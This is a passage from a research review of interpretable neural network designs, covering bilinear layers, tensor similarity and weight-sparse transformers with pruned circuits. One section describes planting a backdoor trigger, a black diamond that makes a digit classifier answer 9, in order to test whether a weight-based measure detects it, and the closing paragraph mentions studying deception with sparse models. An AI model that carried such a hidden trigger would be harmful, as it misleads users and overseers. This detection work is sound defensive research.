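A ReLU layer can approximate this formula by replacing each square *t*² with 2|*t*|. Each absolute value takes two neurons, so the layer needs eight. For 3 + 6 it gives −0.19. The error also depends on which numbers produce the sum. On the same dial, 0 + 0 and 1 + 6 both have a true cosine of 1, but the approximation gives 1 for 0 + 0 and 1.41 for 1 + 6. Trained ReLU networks reduce such errors by spreading the work over many neurons, and Yip and colleagues needed an argument about numerical integration to explain how the errors cancel. The bilinear layer requires no such argument because its matrix already explains the computation.

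### From a proposal to trained networks

Sharkey's note contains no experiments. Its main result extends the work of Elhage and colleagues, who had analysed transformers without MLP layers. Sharkey showed that a complete one-layer transformer can be written as a sum of separate paths if its MLP layer is bilinear. The bilinear layer multiplies two factors, each of which can come either directly from a token's embedding or through an attention head, so the layer contributes four kinds of term. He did not write out the formulas for deeper transformers, which he described as lengthy.

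He also hoped that bilinear layers would help if networks turned out to have too many features to list. Researchers might then study how a layer constructs its features from a smaller set, much as one can understand a program without listing all its possible outputs.

*Weight-based Decomposition* (2024) followed up on the proposal and introduced the eigenvector method. Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) developed the method further in *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability* and applied it to larger language models.

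### Reading digits from the weights

Pearce and colleagues trained networks with one bilinear layer on MNIST, the handwritten digits that Casper had used in his challenge. Each digit's logit has its own interaction matrix with up to 512 eigenvectors, but only a few eigenvalues were large. The researchers plotted the eigenvectors as images. For the digit 5, the two strongest positive eigenvectors match the horizontal stroke at the top, in slightly different positions, and the next two match the lower part. A strong negative eigenvector matches an upward curve at the top right, where a 5 should have a horizontal stroke. In a network that classifies clothes, the eigenvectors detect edges, such as the edges of the gap between trouser legs.

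These patterns were stable across training runs, with a cosine similarity of 0.8 to 0.9 between the strongest eigenvectors for each digit. Keeping only a handful of eigenvectors per digit lowered accuracy by about 0.01%. The plots also showed that in networks trained without added noise, some eigenvectors relied on stray pixels near the edge of the image, a sign of overfitting. Adding random noise to the training images produced cleaner patterns.

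To test the method on a known rule, Pearce and colleagues trained a bilinear network on Casper's image task, which assigns one class to images that are very close to a secret template or very far from it. The network had one large positive eigenvalue, and its eigenvector resembled the template. Squaring an image's match with this eigenvector gives a large value for both the template and its negative, so this one pattern is enough for the task. Heimersheim and Hobbhahn had needed several methods and a hint to find the template in Casper's original network. But the comparison favors the bilinear layer, because its squares suit the rule and Pearce and colleagues knew the answer in advance. The bilinear method also doesn't work on Casper's original network.

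As a stronger check, Pearce and colleagues predicted how the networks would fail. Without running the networks, they used the eigenvectors to construct masks, which are patterns that make a network mistake other digits for a 3 when added to an image. A mask can't simply copy an eigenvector, because the eigenvectors of different digits overlap. Suppose the eigenvectors were (1, 0) for a 3 and (0.6, 0.8) for an 8. Adding (1, 0) to an image would also raise its match with the 8's eigenvector by 0.6, whereas adding (1, −0.75) would raise only its match with the 3's. The researchers calculated their masks the same way, from the ten strongest positive eigenvectors.

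The masks lowered accuracy much more than the same masks with their pixels shuffled, and the networks classified more images as 3. In a network trained without noise, masks limited to the rarely used pixels at the edge also worked, which confirmed the fault seen in the plots. These experiments show that the eigenvectors affect the answers, but small, shallow networks that classify digits are among the easiest to interpret.

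### Small language models

In a deep language model, the output of a middle layer has no predefined meaning like "the logit for 5". Pearce and colleagues therefore used sparse autoencoders to find features before and after a bilinear layer, then calculated from the weights how pairs of input features produce each output feature.

Their main example, which they say they cherry-picked, comes from a six-layer model with 33 million parameters, trained on children's stories. One output feature is active on words such as "not" and "never", and makes positive words such as "good" more likely to follow. Its largest interactions are between features for negation and features that predict negative words such as "bad". Features of the same kind interact little with each other, so the output feature needs both kinds, like an AND gate.

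Two eigenvalues stand out, 0.62 and −0.66, which is the pattern one would expect from a product, since *st* equals ¼[(*s* + *t*)² − (*s* − *t*)²]. The two squares cancel if only *s* is active, and the positive one is larger if both are. Using just these two eigenvectors, the researchers approximated the feature's activation with a correlation of 0.66.

Pearce and colleagues repeated the approximation for many features in this model and in two larger ones, with 162 million and 335 million parameters. On inputs where the feature was active, a single eigenvector gave an average correlation of about 0.65, and two gave more than 0.75 for most features. The correlations were generally lower on other inputs. Although the interactions between features come from the weights, the features themselves come from an autoencoder trained on data, and the correlations depend on that training. When they trained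 one autoencoder for 16 times as long as another, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, although the reconstruction error hardly changed.

### What the change costs

Many current language models already use a similar layer, the gated linear unit, in which one of the two sums passes through a nonlinear function before the multiplication. The most common version, SwiGLU, uses a smooth function called Swish, while ReGLU uses ReLU. A bilinear layer is a gated linear unit without that function. According to Sharkey, Noam Shazeer found in 2020 that at about 120 million parameters, bilinear layers did at least as well as ordinary ReLU layers of the same size and only slightly worse than SwiGLU.

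Pearce and colleagues compared the three designs in six-layer models with about 30 million parameters:

| Loss after | Bilinear | ReGLU | SwiGLU |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same amount of data | 1.337 | 1.332 | 1.321 |
| The same training time | 1.337 | 1.337 | 1.336 |

The SwiGLU model needed 6% less data to reach the bilinear model's loss, but the bilinear model processed data faster. This speed advantage could disappear with more efficient code for the other layers. Even so, the penalty for using bilinear layers is far smaller than for using KANs or training with bottlenecks in front of every layer.

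Researchers can also remove the nonlinearity from an existing model gradually. Swish is *x* · sigmoid(β*x*), and when β reaches zero it becomes *x*/2, which is linear. Pearce and colleagues lowered β to zero over 120 million tokens in TinyLlama, a 1.1-billion-parameter model, then trained it on another 280 million. Its final loss was about 0.05 higher than that of a copy that kept Swish, and the gap was still shrinking. They did not try to interpret the converted model.

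*Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form* (2025) describes how to avoid retraining by calculating the quadratic function that best fits an ordinary layer on normally distributed inputs. The same kind of analysis applies to this function, but the function only approximates the layer, so an explanation of it may leave out something the layer does.

### Stacking the layers

The algebra becomes much harder with several bilinear layers. Each layer can double the degree of the polynomial, so three layers can produce products of eight inputs. A quadratic in 256 inputs has about 33,000 possible terms, while a polynomial of degree eight has about 500 trillion, too many to write out. But the whole polynomial is still a combination of small tensors (tables of numbers with three or more indices), one for each layer, and researchers can calculate some of its properties from these tensors.

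Dooms, Gauderis and colleagues (2025), in *Compositionality Unlocks Deep Interpretable Models*, did this for a three-layer network that reads house numbers in street photographs. Their algorithm ranks the dimensions between layers by how much they matter to the whole network, including the layers before and after. They could remove about 70% of the dimensions without losing accuracy. Analysing each layer separately would have hidden how simple the network was: by one measure, between 83 and 229 dimensions mattered in single layers, compared with between 2 and 13 when they analysed the whole network.

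The simplified network did most of its multiplying in the last layer. In the other two, about 90% of the weight, measured by size, was on products of an input and a constant, so those layers mostly computed weighted sums. This let Dooms and colleagues trace the last layer's eigenvectors back to the pixels, where they looked like typical digits. But it also made the network a weak test of whether researchers can follow products of products. Dooms and colleagues acknowledge that deeper models may have complicated interactions across layers that are harder to interpret.

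The paper reports that bilinear networks with one to four layers classified between 83.8% and 86.5% of the images correctly, about two percentage points less than ReLU networks of the same depth. It describes the two kinds of network as equally accurate despite this small gap.

### Attention without exponentials

Ordinary attention isn't a polynomial either, because it uses exponentials to turn scores into proportions. In bilinear attention, each head computes two scores for every earlier position and multiplies them. Each score contains two factors from the residual stream, and the copied vector adds another, so the output is a polynomial of degree five.

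In *Tensor-Transformer Variants are Surprisingly Performant*, Riggs (2026) trained language models with about 500 million parameters to compare the designs. Replacing SwiGLU with a bilinear layer made almost no difference. The model with bilinear attention needed about 4% more data to reach the same loss, though it also had about 10% more parameters. Allowing for such complications, Riggs guesses that bilinear attention is between 15% worse and 10% better than ordinary attention. In smaller models, about the size of GPT-2, the new designs did much worse. Riggs suspects this is because others had tuned the training settings for ordinary attention at exactly that size. His models weren't pure polynomials, because they rescaled some vectors inside the attention heads.

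*TensorLens* (2026) writes a transformer without such a redesign as a single tensor, but the tensor's entries depend on the input. Each tensor therefore describes only what the transformer does with one text.

### Comparing whole networks

Two networks can compute the same function with different weights. One might multiply *x*₁ by *x*₂, while another computes ¼[(*x*₁ + *x*₂)² − (*x*₁ − *x*₂)²]. *When Are Two Networks the Same?* (Nissen Gonzalez, Albuquerque and colleagues, 2026) introduces tensor similarity, a measure that can be used to identify such cases. It generalises cosine similarity from vectors to whole polynomials and equals 1 only if the two functions are the same up to a positive factor. It reflects how closely the outputs agree on average over normally distributed inputs, but the researchers calculate it from the weights alone.

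They tested whether it could detect a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that occurs only when the input contains a particular trigger. They first trained a one-layer network on house numbers, then added a small black diamond to 10% of the training images and labelled those images as 9. The network learned to answer 9 for 96% of images with the diamond, while its accuracy on normal images remained above 80%. For each measure, the researchers calculated how much more similar saved copies from the same period were than copies from different periods. A higher score means that the measure shows the change more clearly:

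| What they compared | Score |
|---|---|
| Outputs on normal images | 0.09 |
| Weights, entry by entry | 0.15 |
| Tensor similarity | 0.24 |
| Tensor similarity for the digit 9 only | 0.43 |
| Outputs on images with the diamond | 0.62 |

Comparing outputs on images with the diamond works best, but it requires knowing the trigger already. Tensor similarity pointed to the digit 9 without that knowledge, though it required copies from before the attack and didn't show what the trigger looked like. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues say they gave a more thorough demonstration of detecting changes than of finding the parts that cause them.

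They also trained a single bilinear layer with 64 neurons to add modulo 113. It grokked, like the transformer that Nanda and colleagues studied, and tensor similarity showed that the network kept changing after its test accuracy had jumped. The network's frequencies settled only near the end of training. Their largest test was a two-layer language model with 2.9 million parameters, with bilinear attention and no MLP layers. Tensor similarity showed distinct stages of training that other measures blurred, but it didn't reveal what the model learned in each stage.

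### Objections and replies

Eigenvectors can't line up with every feature in superposition, because eigenvectors are always at right angles to each other and those features are not. For example, if an output is (*f*₁ · *x*)² + (*f*₂ · *x*)² and the directions *f*₁ and *f*₂ are 60 degrees apart, the eigenvectors are *f*₁ + *f*₂ and *f*₁ − *f*₂, with eigenvalues 1.5 and 0.5. Each eigenvector mixes the two features. Even in the Clock example, the eigenvectors are harder to read than the matrix, which shows two products directly. They also aren't unique, because each eigenvalue occurs twice and any two perpendicular directions in the same plane would do.

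Pearce and colleagues accept that an eigenvector may not have a single meaning. They suggest splitting the tensor into patterns that needn't be at right angles to each other, as sparse autoencoders do with activations. *Bilinear autoencoders find interpretable manifolds* (2026) pursues a related idea, using quadratic functions as features instead of single directions. Unlike a single direction, a quadratic function can describe a circle, such as the one some language models use for the days of the week. The paper leaves ablation tests of whether models rely on these features to future work.

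A bilinear layer does nothing to prevent superposition. Sharkey's proposal assumes that features will overlap, since its aim is to understand how a layer combines them. Researchers still have to find the features before they can interpret the interactions, and in language models they have used autoencoders to find them.

*Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (2026), which studies networks whose weights are mostly zero, argues that analyses like those of Pearce and colleagues also have another weakness. They start from a behaviour someone already has in mind, so they never give an overall account of what a model contains. Pearce and colleagues do have a method that needs no chosen output. When they applied it to the digit network, the most important distinction was between digits with a strong vertical line, such as 1, 4 and 7, and those with a horizontal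 one, mainly 5. But they found the results no easier to interpret than those for single digits, and they didn't try the method on a language model.

The number of terms also remains a problem in deep models. When a reader told Riggs that Redwood Research had done very similar experiments in 2022, he replied that Redwood seemed to have split ordinary networks into terms of different degrees. He said this approach would fail on his models too, because the number of terms grows exponentially. Methods such as tensor similarity avoid listing the terms, but they produce a score rather than a description of an algorithm.

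Work on these designs is at an early stage. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) surveys how researchers use tensors at each stage of building and studying language models. Interpretability is the least developed area it covers, apart from tokenization. Nissen Gonzalez and colleagues concede that their method doesn't apply to most leading models, and that developers would have no reason to switch to bilinear models if these performed worse. But they argue that bilinear models would still be useful for testing interpretability methods, and that the evidence so far suggests these models can perform competitively. Riggs doubts that companies would use bilinear layers in their most capable models if doing so required, say, 50% more training. He thinks the layers could still be useful for narrow tasks such as driving, where a reliable model that people understand may be preferable to a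 generally capable one.

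## Forcing most connections to zero: weight-sparse transformers

A bilinear layer has a simple formula, but each of its neurons may still take input from every dimension of the residual stream. Other researchers keep the standard arithmetic and remove most of the connections, so that a person can follow the few that remain.

### Charging a network for long connections

Liu, Gan and Tegmark (2023), in *Seeing is Believing*, started from a difference between artificial networks and brains. A long connection costs a brain energy and space, so cells that work together tend to lie close together. The neurons of an artificial network have no location, and shuffling them within a layer, along with their weights, changes nothing. Ziming Liu, who later led the development of KANs, and his colleagues gave each neuron a position on a plane and added a penalty to the loss:

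λ Σ *d*|*w*|

Here *w* is a connection's weight, *d* is its length and λ sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose two layers are 0.5 apart, and length is the vertical distance plus the horizontal distance. A connection to the neuron directly above has length 0.5, and one to a neuron 2 units to the side has length 2.5, so the penalty for the same weight is five times as large. Training therefore shrinks most weights almost to zero and keeps a long connection only if it reduces the error considerably.

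Small adjustments can't move a neuron that starts out in the wrong place, so every 200 steps the method swaps pairs of neurons in the same layer, along with their weights, when doing so would shorten their connections. The swaps don't change the network's output. Liu and colleagues call the whole procedure brain-inspired modular training.

On synthetic tasks, a plot of the remaining connections often showed how the network divided the computation. A network that had to compute both *x*₂² + sin(π*x*₄) and (*x*₁ + *x*₃)³ split into two unconnected parts, one for each formula. In another, which learned the distance √((*x*₁ − *x*₂)² + (*x*₃ − *x*₄)²), one layer had a single active neuron, which carried the quantity under the square root.

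For addition modulo 59, the network looked like a tree with three branches. Two of them arranged the numbers in circles and the third in a bow tie. Nanda and colleagues had needed a Fourier transform to find such circles, but here single neurons held the coordinates, probably because the penalty also applied to the embeddings. Removing one branch lowered the accuracy from 100% to between 15% and 34%. This steep fall fits better with the account by Nanda and colleagues, in which several frequencies together single out the right answer, than with Liu and colleagues' comparison of the branches to voters in a majority vote. If each branch were usually right by itself, the remaining two should still do well.

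A network that combined permutations of four objects kept only nine active embedding neurons. Liu and colleagues took this as support for the matrix account by Chughtai and colleagues, because a 3 × 3 matrix, which has nine entries, can represent each permutation. The results in their appendix fit that account less well. One of the nine neurons records only whether a permutation is even or odd, and the others correspond to subgroups or cosets, the sets that Stander and colleagues later found in similar networks. The best linear map from the matrices to the embeddings left 56% of the embeddings' squared size unexplained.

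The penalty made the networks, all of them tiny, slightly worse. Accuracy on handwritten digits fell from 98.5% to 98.0%, and errors on the formulas rose by factors of 1.3 to 11, though they stayed small. Seet, Bozenhard and Osterman (2026), in *Enhancing AI Interpretability through Localised Architectures*, add that the positions are arbitrary, because the hardware handles long connections as easily as short ones.

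### Keeping only the largest weights

In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) at OpenAI trained transformers similar to GPT-2 with a strict limit on the number of nonzero weights instead of a penalty on them. After each training step, they kept the entries with the largest absolute values in each weight matrix and set the rest to zero. With a limit of one half, for example, the weights 0.9, −0.7, 0.2 and −0.1 would become 0.9, −0.7, 0 and 0. The next step still updates the zeroed weights, and any that become large enough are kept.

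All the weights can be nonzero at the start of training, and the number allowed falls gradually, usually over the first half of the run. In the sparsest models, only about 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero at the end. Gao and colleagues also kept only the largest quarter of the activations in most places in the network.

The limit on nonzero weights discourages the network from spreading a feature across many neurons. If ten neurons share a feature, the network needs at least ten connections to write it and ten more to read it. If the feature has its own neuron, one of each may be enough, which leaves more connections for other features. One part of the model, a table that predicts the next token from the current one alone, stays dense. The table handles common pairs of tokens, so the model doesn't have to use its limited connections on them.

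Unlike the small networks that add numbers or find the largest one, these weight-sparse transformers are language models. They learned to continue ordinary Python code from a collection of 35 billion tokens written by versions of GPT-4. The artificial tasks were used only after training, to test the models.

The researchers made 20 of these tasks by hand. In each, the model chooses between two continuations of a short piece of code. In one task, a line begins with "while True" or "return True", and the model must decide whether a colon or a new line comes next. In another, the model must remember whether a variable holds a set or a string, because Python adds items to them in different ways.

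### Cutting out the circuit for a task

Gao and colleagues then looked for the smallest part of the model that could do each task. They divided the model into nodes, each of which is a neuron, a single channel inside an attention head, or a point where a layer reads or writes one dimension of the residual stream. An edge is a nonzero weight between two nodes.

Gao and colleagues' pruning method gives each node a switch that, when off, fixes the node's activation at its mean over the training text. A second round of training adjusts only the switches, to minimise the task loss plus a penalty for every node left on. An on-off switch has no useful gradient for training, so the method uses the gradient of a smooth curve instead. They usually looked for the smallest circuit with a task loss of 0.15, which corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer.

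On average across the tasks, the circuits in a sparse model had about one-sixteenth as many edges as those in a dense model with a similar loss on code. The circuits were also necessary, since the model did much worse on the tasks when the researchers removed only the circuits' nodes.

Allowing fewer nonzero weights made the circuits smaller but the model worse at predicting code. Widening the model without adding nonzero weights made the circuits smaller and the predictions better.

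### Closing a string with the right quotation mark

Python accepts single or double quotation marks around a string, but the closing mark must match the opening one. In this task, the string starts right after an opening parenthesis, and the parenthesis and quotation mark form a single token, either `('` or `("`.

The circuit has 12 nodes and 9 edges and works in two steps:

1. Two neurons in the first MLP layer read the token's embedding. One is positive for both opening tokens and serves as a quote detector. The other is positive for `("` and negative for `('`, so it records the type of quote.
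2. A head in a later layer uses the detector to decide where to attend and copies the type from there to the current position. Its output raises the logit of the matching closing token.

Suppose the detector is 1 at the opening token and 0 at the 20 other tokens, and the head multiplies it by 8 to get the attention scores. The opening token then receives *e*⁸/(*e*⁸ + 20), or 99.3%, of the attention. If its type is −1, which marks a single quote, the head writes −0.993 at the current position, which raises the logit of `')` and lowers that of `")`.

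This works only if the head's query, the signal from the current position that helps determine where the head attends, is the same whatever token is there. Gao and colleagues tested this on ordinary code by fixing the query at a constant. This raised the loss by about 18% as much as removing the head's output did, so the constant is a good but inexact approximation. Some of the nodes, but not all, also had a single meaning across the whole training text.

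The two neurons and the two attention channels have only 41 connections to the rest of the model, including the 9 in the circuit. Gao and colleagues think someone could have found this circuit by following connections, without using a task to locate it.

### Measuring nesting depth by averaging

In another task, the model must end a simple list with `]` and a list inside a list with `]]`. It estimates the nesting depth from how common opening brackets have been so far, rather than keeping a stack of open brackets as a method for Dyck languages would.

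The embedding of `[` writes to three channels of the residual stream. A head in an early layer adds these up into a bracket detector. The head attends almost equally to every position, so it writes the detector's average over the whole context to a single channel. A head in a later layer turns this average into a yes-or-no answer using an attention sink, a fixed extra score that absorbs attention and contributes nothing to the output. If the average is low, the sink takes nearly all the attention and the head writes almost nothing. If the average is high enough to outweigh the sink, the head writes a positive value, which raises the logit of `]]`.

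An average depends on the number of tokens as well as the number of brackets. Suppose the detector is 1 at every opening bracket and 0 elsewhere, and the model answers `]]` whenever the average is above 0.15:

| Text so far | Opening brackets | Tokens | Average | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Short simple list | 1 | 10 | 0.10 | `]`, right |
| Short nested list | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, right |
| Long nested list | 2 | 40 | 0.05 | `]`, wrong |
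| Simple list after a stray `[` | 2 | 10 | 0.20 | `]]`, wrong |

Both kinds of failure occurred in the model. On long nested lists, even the unpruned model tended to output `]`, and its errors closely tracked the strength of the signal in the depth channel. A code comment with unmatched brackets made it output `]]` after a simple list. This is a strong test because Gao and colleagues predicted from the circuit how the model would fail on inputs they hadn't used to find the circuit.

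Dense models of similar ability also failed on long lists, which suggests they may estimate depth in a similar way. This evidence is weaker, though, because other methods could also get worse on longer lists.

The researchers simplified the circuit to 7 nodes and 4 edges partly by hand, removing parts that seemed redundant and scaling up others to compensate. For example, a second attention layer strengthens the signal in the depth channel. When they replaced its contribution with a multiple of the earlier signal, the loss on ordinary code rose about a sixth as much as when they removed it. The circuit's six channels have 283 connections to the rest of the model, and the parts left out of the description have another 1,217. Gao and colleagues doubt that anyone could easily trace this circuit without the task.

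They also partly explained how a model tracks whether a variable called "current" is a set or a string. When the code creates the variable, one head copies its name to the token that shows its type. When the name appears again, another head uses it to find that token and retrieve the type.

### What the readable models cost

Gao and colleagues chose these three circuits because they looked simple, and spent about a researcher-day on each. When Leo Gao announced the work on the AI Alignment Forum, Daniel Kokotajlo, who forecasts AI progress, asked how the method could scale. He expected the circuitry for a model's high-level goals to involve far more than two neurons and two attention channels. Gao and colleagues concede in the paper that circuits for complex behaviour would be extremely large, that people might need AI systems to interpret them, and that some complex behaviour may have no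 simple description.

The models also need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation to train and run as dense models of similar ability. Bilinear layers and the bottlenecks of Mack and colleagues add far less. Part of the reason is that graphics processors are built to multiply solid blocks of numbers, and scattered nonzero weights don't form such blocks. On Nvidia's H100, the units that multiply blocks perform about 989 trillion operations per second, while the rest of the chip performs about 60 trillion. Better software would help, but Gao and colleagues argue that even a specially designed chip couldn't close the gap, because it would need extra space to route each weight separately.

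In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao calls having to train readable models from scratch a "terrible cost". He accepts it to get clean circuits, because weight sparsity is a simple way to guarantee that features interact with only a few others, without interference from overlapping directions.

Training on more text improved the models' predictions but generally made the circuits larger. Gao and colleagues had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and Barez and colleagues still list this as an open problem.

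### A replication, and a warning about pruning

*Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful* (Drori, 2026) repeated the main experiment with two-layer models trained on simple stories. On two tasks that required choosing the right pronoun, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense one. On a third task, deciding whether a sentence ends with a question mark, only two of the three sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was less pronounced. The result mostly held up, but Drori also found that pruning can produce circuits that don't reflect what the model does.

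In one test, the model had to end a sentence with "when" if it began with a woman's name and with "is" if it began with a man's. The model had no reason to have learned this nonsense task, yet pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that did it correctly more than 95% of the time. A real pronoun task needed about 10 nodes, which is not many fewer.

Another test used sentences such as "when leo went to the shop, mia urged him", where the pronoun refers to the first person named. Drori pruned only on sentences with one man and one woman, so a circuit could also succeed by choosing the opposite of the second person's gender. The full model was right 81% of the time when both people had the same gender, so it must have been using the first name. Of 100 pruning runs, 77 reached the target loss, and many of those produced a circuit that used the second name and failed when the genders matched.

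Some nodes also changed their function. One responded to men's names in the complete model and to women's names in the pruned one. In another circuit, a head that had attended to the name now attended equally to every word.

Pruning can mislead partly because the model rescales its activations before the final answer. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 to the right answer's direction, and pruning keeps only five of them but also removes most of the other activity. The total for the right answer falls from 10 to 0.5, but rescaling enlarges what is left, so the circuit can still give a confident answer. When Drori kept the scale at its original value, the circuits became much larger. On the two-person task, this made the circuits from one model generalise better but those from a smaller model generalise worse.

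A commenter who works on parameter decomposition had seen similar problems and suggested a test like VPD's, in which the circuit must still work when an adversary chooses which rejected nodes to restore.

Drori's circuits may be less faithful than OpenAI's. Drori set removed nodes to zero rather than to their mean values because this gave smaller circuits, but later thought using the means might have been more faithful. Using the means would also have required about 100 nodes for the simple pronoun task. Drori blames the pruning method and says the results have little bearing on whether sparse training is worthwhile.

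For the nesting circuit, the correct predictions about the complete model are good evidence that pruning didn't create the mechanism. The 16-fold difference is less certain because it is an average over circuits, most of which weren't checked this way. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that their circuits don't pass full causal scrubbing, a stricter test than fixing the removed nodes at their mean values.

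### Can a single weight be explained?

Pruning starts with a task, so it doesn't help explain weights that no chosen task uses. In *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* (July 2026), Arnau Marin-Llobet and Stefan Heimersheim instead picked nonzero weights at random from the MLP layers and tried to describe when each one matters.

The researchers set one weight to zero and recorded where in a large text the model's predictions changed most. A language model looked at these places and wrote up to 100 candidate descriptions, such as "the current word is import or from", as short Python programs. To test a description, they removed the weight everywhere except where the description applied. If the description is accurate, this should undo most of the damage caused by removing the weight everywhere. Then they did the reverse, keeping the weight only where the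 description didn't apply, which should undo very little.

For example, suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 10 units. If keeping the weight only where the description applies reduces the rise to 1 unit, the description recovers 90% of the effect. Suppose also that keeping it only in the other places reduces the rise to 8 units, which recovers 20%. The score is the smaller of 90% and 80% (100% − 20%), so it is 80%. A weight passed if it scored at least 75% and its description applied to no more than half of the text. Without this limit on the text, a description that was always true could recover the whole effect.

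A description may also fit the text it came from by chance. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim therefore tested each description on new text, then required a reliably high average over ten further samples. They compared OpenAI's sparse model with three others: a sparse and a dense model that Drori had trained on the same stories, and Pythia-70m, an ordinary small language model.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed on new text | Passed reliably on ten samples |
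|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Drori's sparse model | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m (dense) | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Even in the dense models, about one weight in eight passed on the original text, but almost none of those descriptions passed the stricter test. Drori's two models are the fairest comparison because they were trained on the same stories. The sparse one had over six times as many weights that passed reliably as the dense one. The order of the four models stayed the same when other language models wrote the descriptions, though the percentages changed by up to 30 points.

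Some descriptions were more specific than a label for the whole neuron. One neuron in OpenAI's model responds to numbers, and several of its nine nonzero input weights handle different cases, such as numbers with one, two or three digits.

Still, 85% of the nonzero weights in the most readable model did not pass reliably. (The paper's abstract gives a range of 12% to 31% for weights with a single short description, which doesn't match the strict rates in its results.) Some of these weights may have a clear role that the short programs couldn't express, since the descriptions mostly looked at only two or three neighbouring tokens. A description that passes also covers only when a weight matters, not what it does. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim count the zero weights as interpretable too, which brings the total to a great majority. That is true in a sense, but most weights are zero because the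 model was built that way, and understanding the model depends on the nonzero ones.

### Bridges to an existing model

Even a perfect explanation of a sparse model is useful only if it carries over to dense models, because nobody would use a sparse model in place of an equally capable dense one that takes a hundredth of the compute to run. Gao and colleagues found that tokens that were hard for their sparse models to predict were usually hard for dense models too, with about as much agreement as between two dense models trained with different seeds. But networks can get similar results by different methods, as the Clock and Pizza networks do.

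Gao and colleagues therefore tried to tie a new sparse model to a particular existing dense one by training it with a bridge between the two before every attention and MLP layer. Each bridge translates the dense model's activations into the sparse model's and back again. Training penalises inaccurate translations. It also runs hybrids of the two models, which might start in the dense model, cross a bridge after two layers and finish in the sparse one. Each hybrid should make the same predictions as the dense model alone. If this works at every bridge, the two models must hold interchangeable information at each stage.

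To test the bridges, the researchers changed one channel in the sparse model and carried the change over to a four-layer dense model. In a string that began with a double quote, they set the quote-type channel to its value for a single quote. The dense model became much more likely to close the string with a single quote. In a second test, changing a channel that indicates whether a line should end in a colon made the dense model more likely to write a colon after "return True", but the effect was weaker.

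These experiments show that a readable channel in the sparse model can be used to find a direction that matters in the dense one. They don't show that the dense model computes or uses this information through the same circuit. Two models can represent the same quote type at every layer and still compute it differently within a layer. The researchers also picked the channels by hand and tested only two.

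Other researchers try to avoid needing a substitute model. Yan and colleagues have split one matrix of Qwen3.5-27B, a model with 27 billion parameters, into sparse factors. To check whether splitting alone made the circuits smaller, they also split matrices exactly into factors that weren't sparse. They concluded that the sparse connections were responsible, which supports Gao's approach, although their method removes one reason to train sparse models from scratch. A 2026 article in the Transformer Circuits Thread raises the possibility that, if researchers could identify the weights between features that come only from interference, they might delete them from an ordinary model and be left with a sparse one. Arora, Wu and colleagues report in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* that the MLP neurons of ordinary language models already give circuits as sparse as those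 from sparse autoencoders, so dense models may need replacing less than Gao and colleagues assumed.

Gao and colleagues have two plans for making sparse models useful despite the computation they require. One is to train a series of them up to about GPT-3's ability and look for patterns that might recur in larger dense models. The other is to build a bridged sparse model for a narrow but important kind of behaviour, such as deception. That would take much less computation than explaining everything a large model does, but it would need bridges that carry over whole circuits, not just single features.
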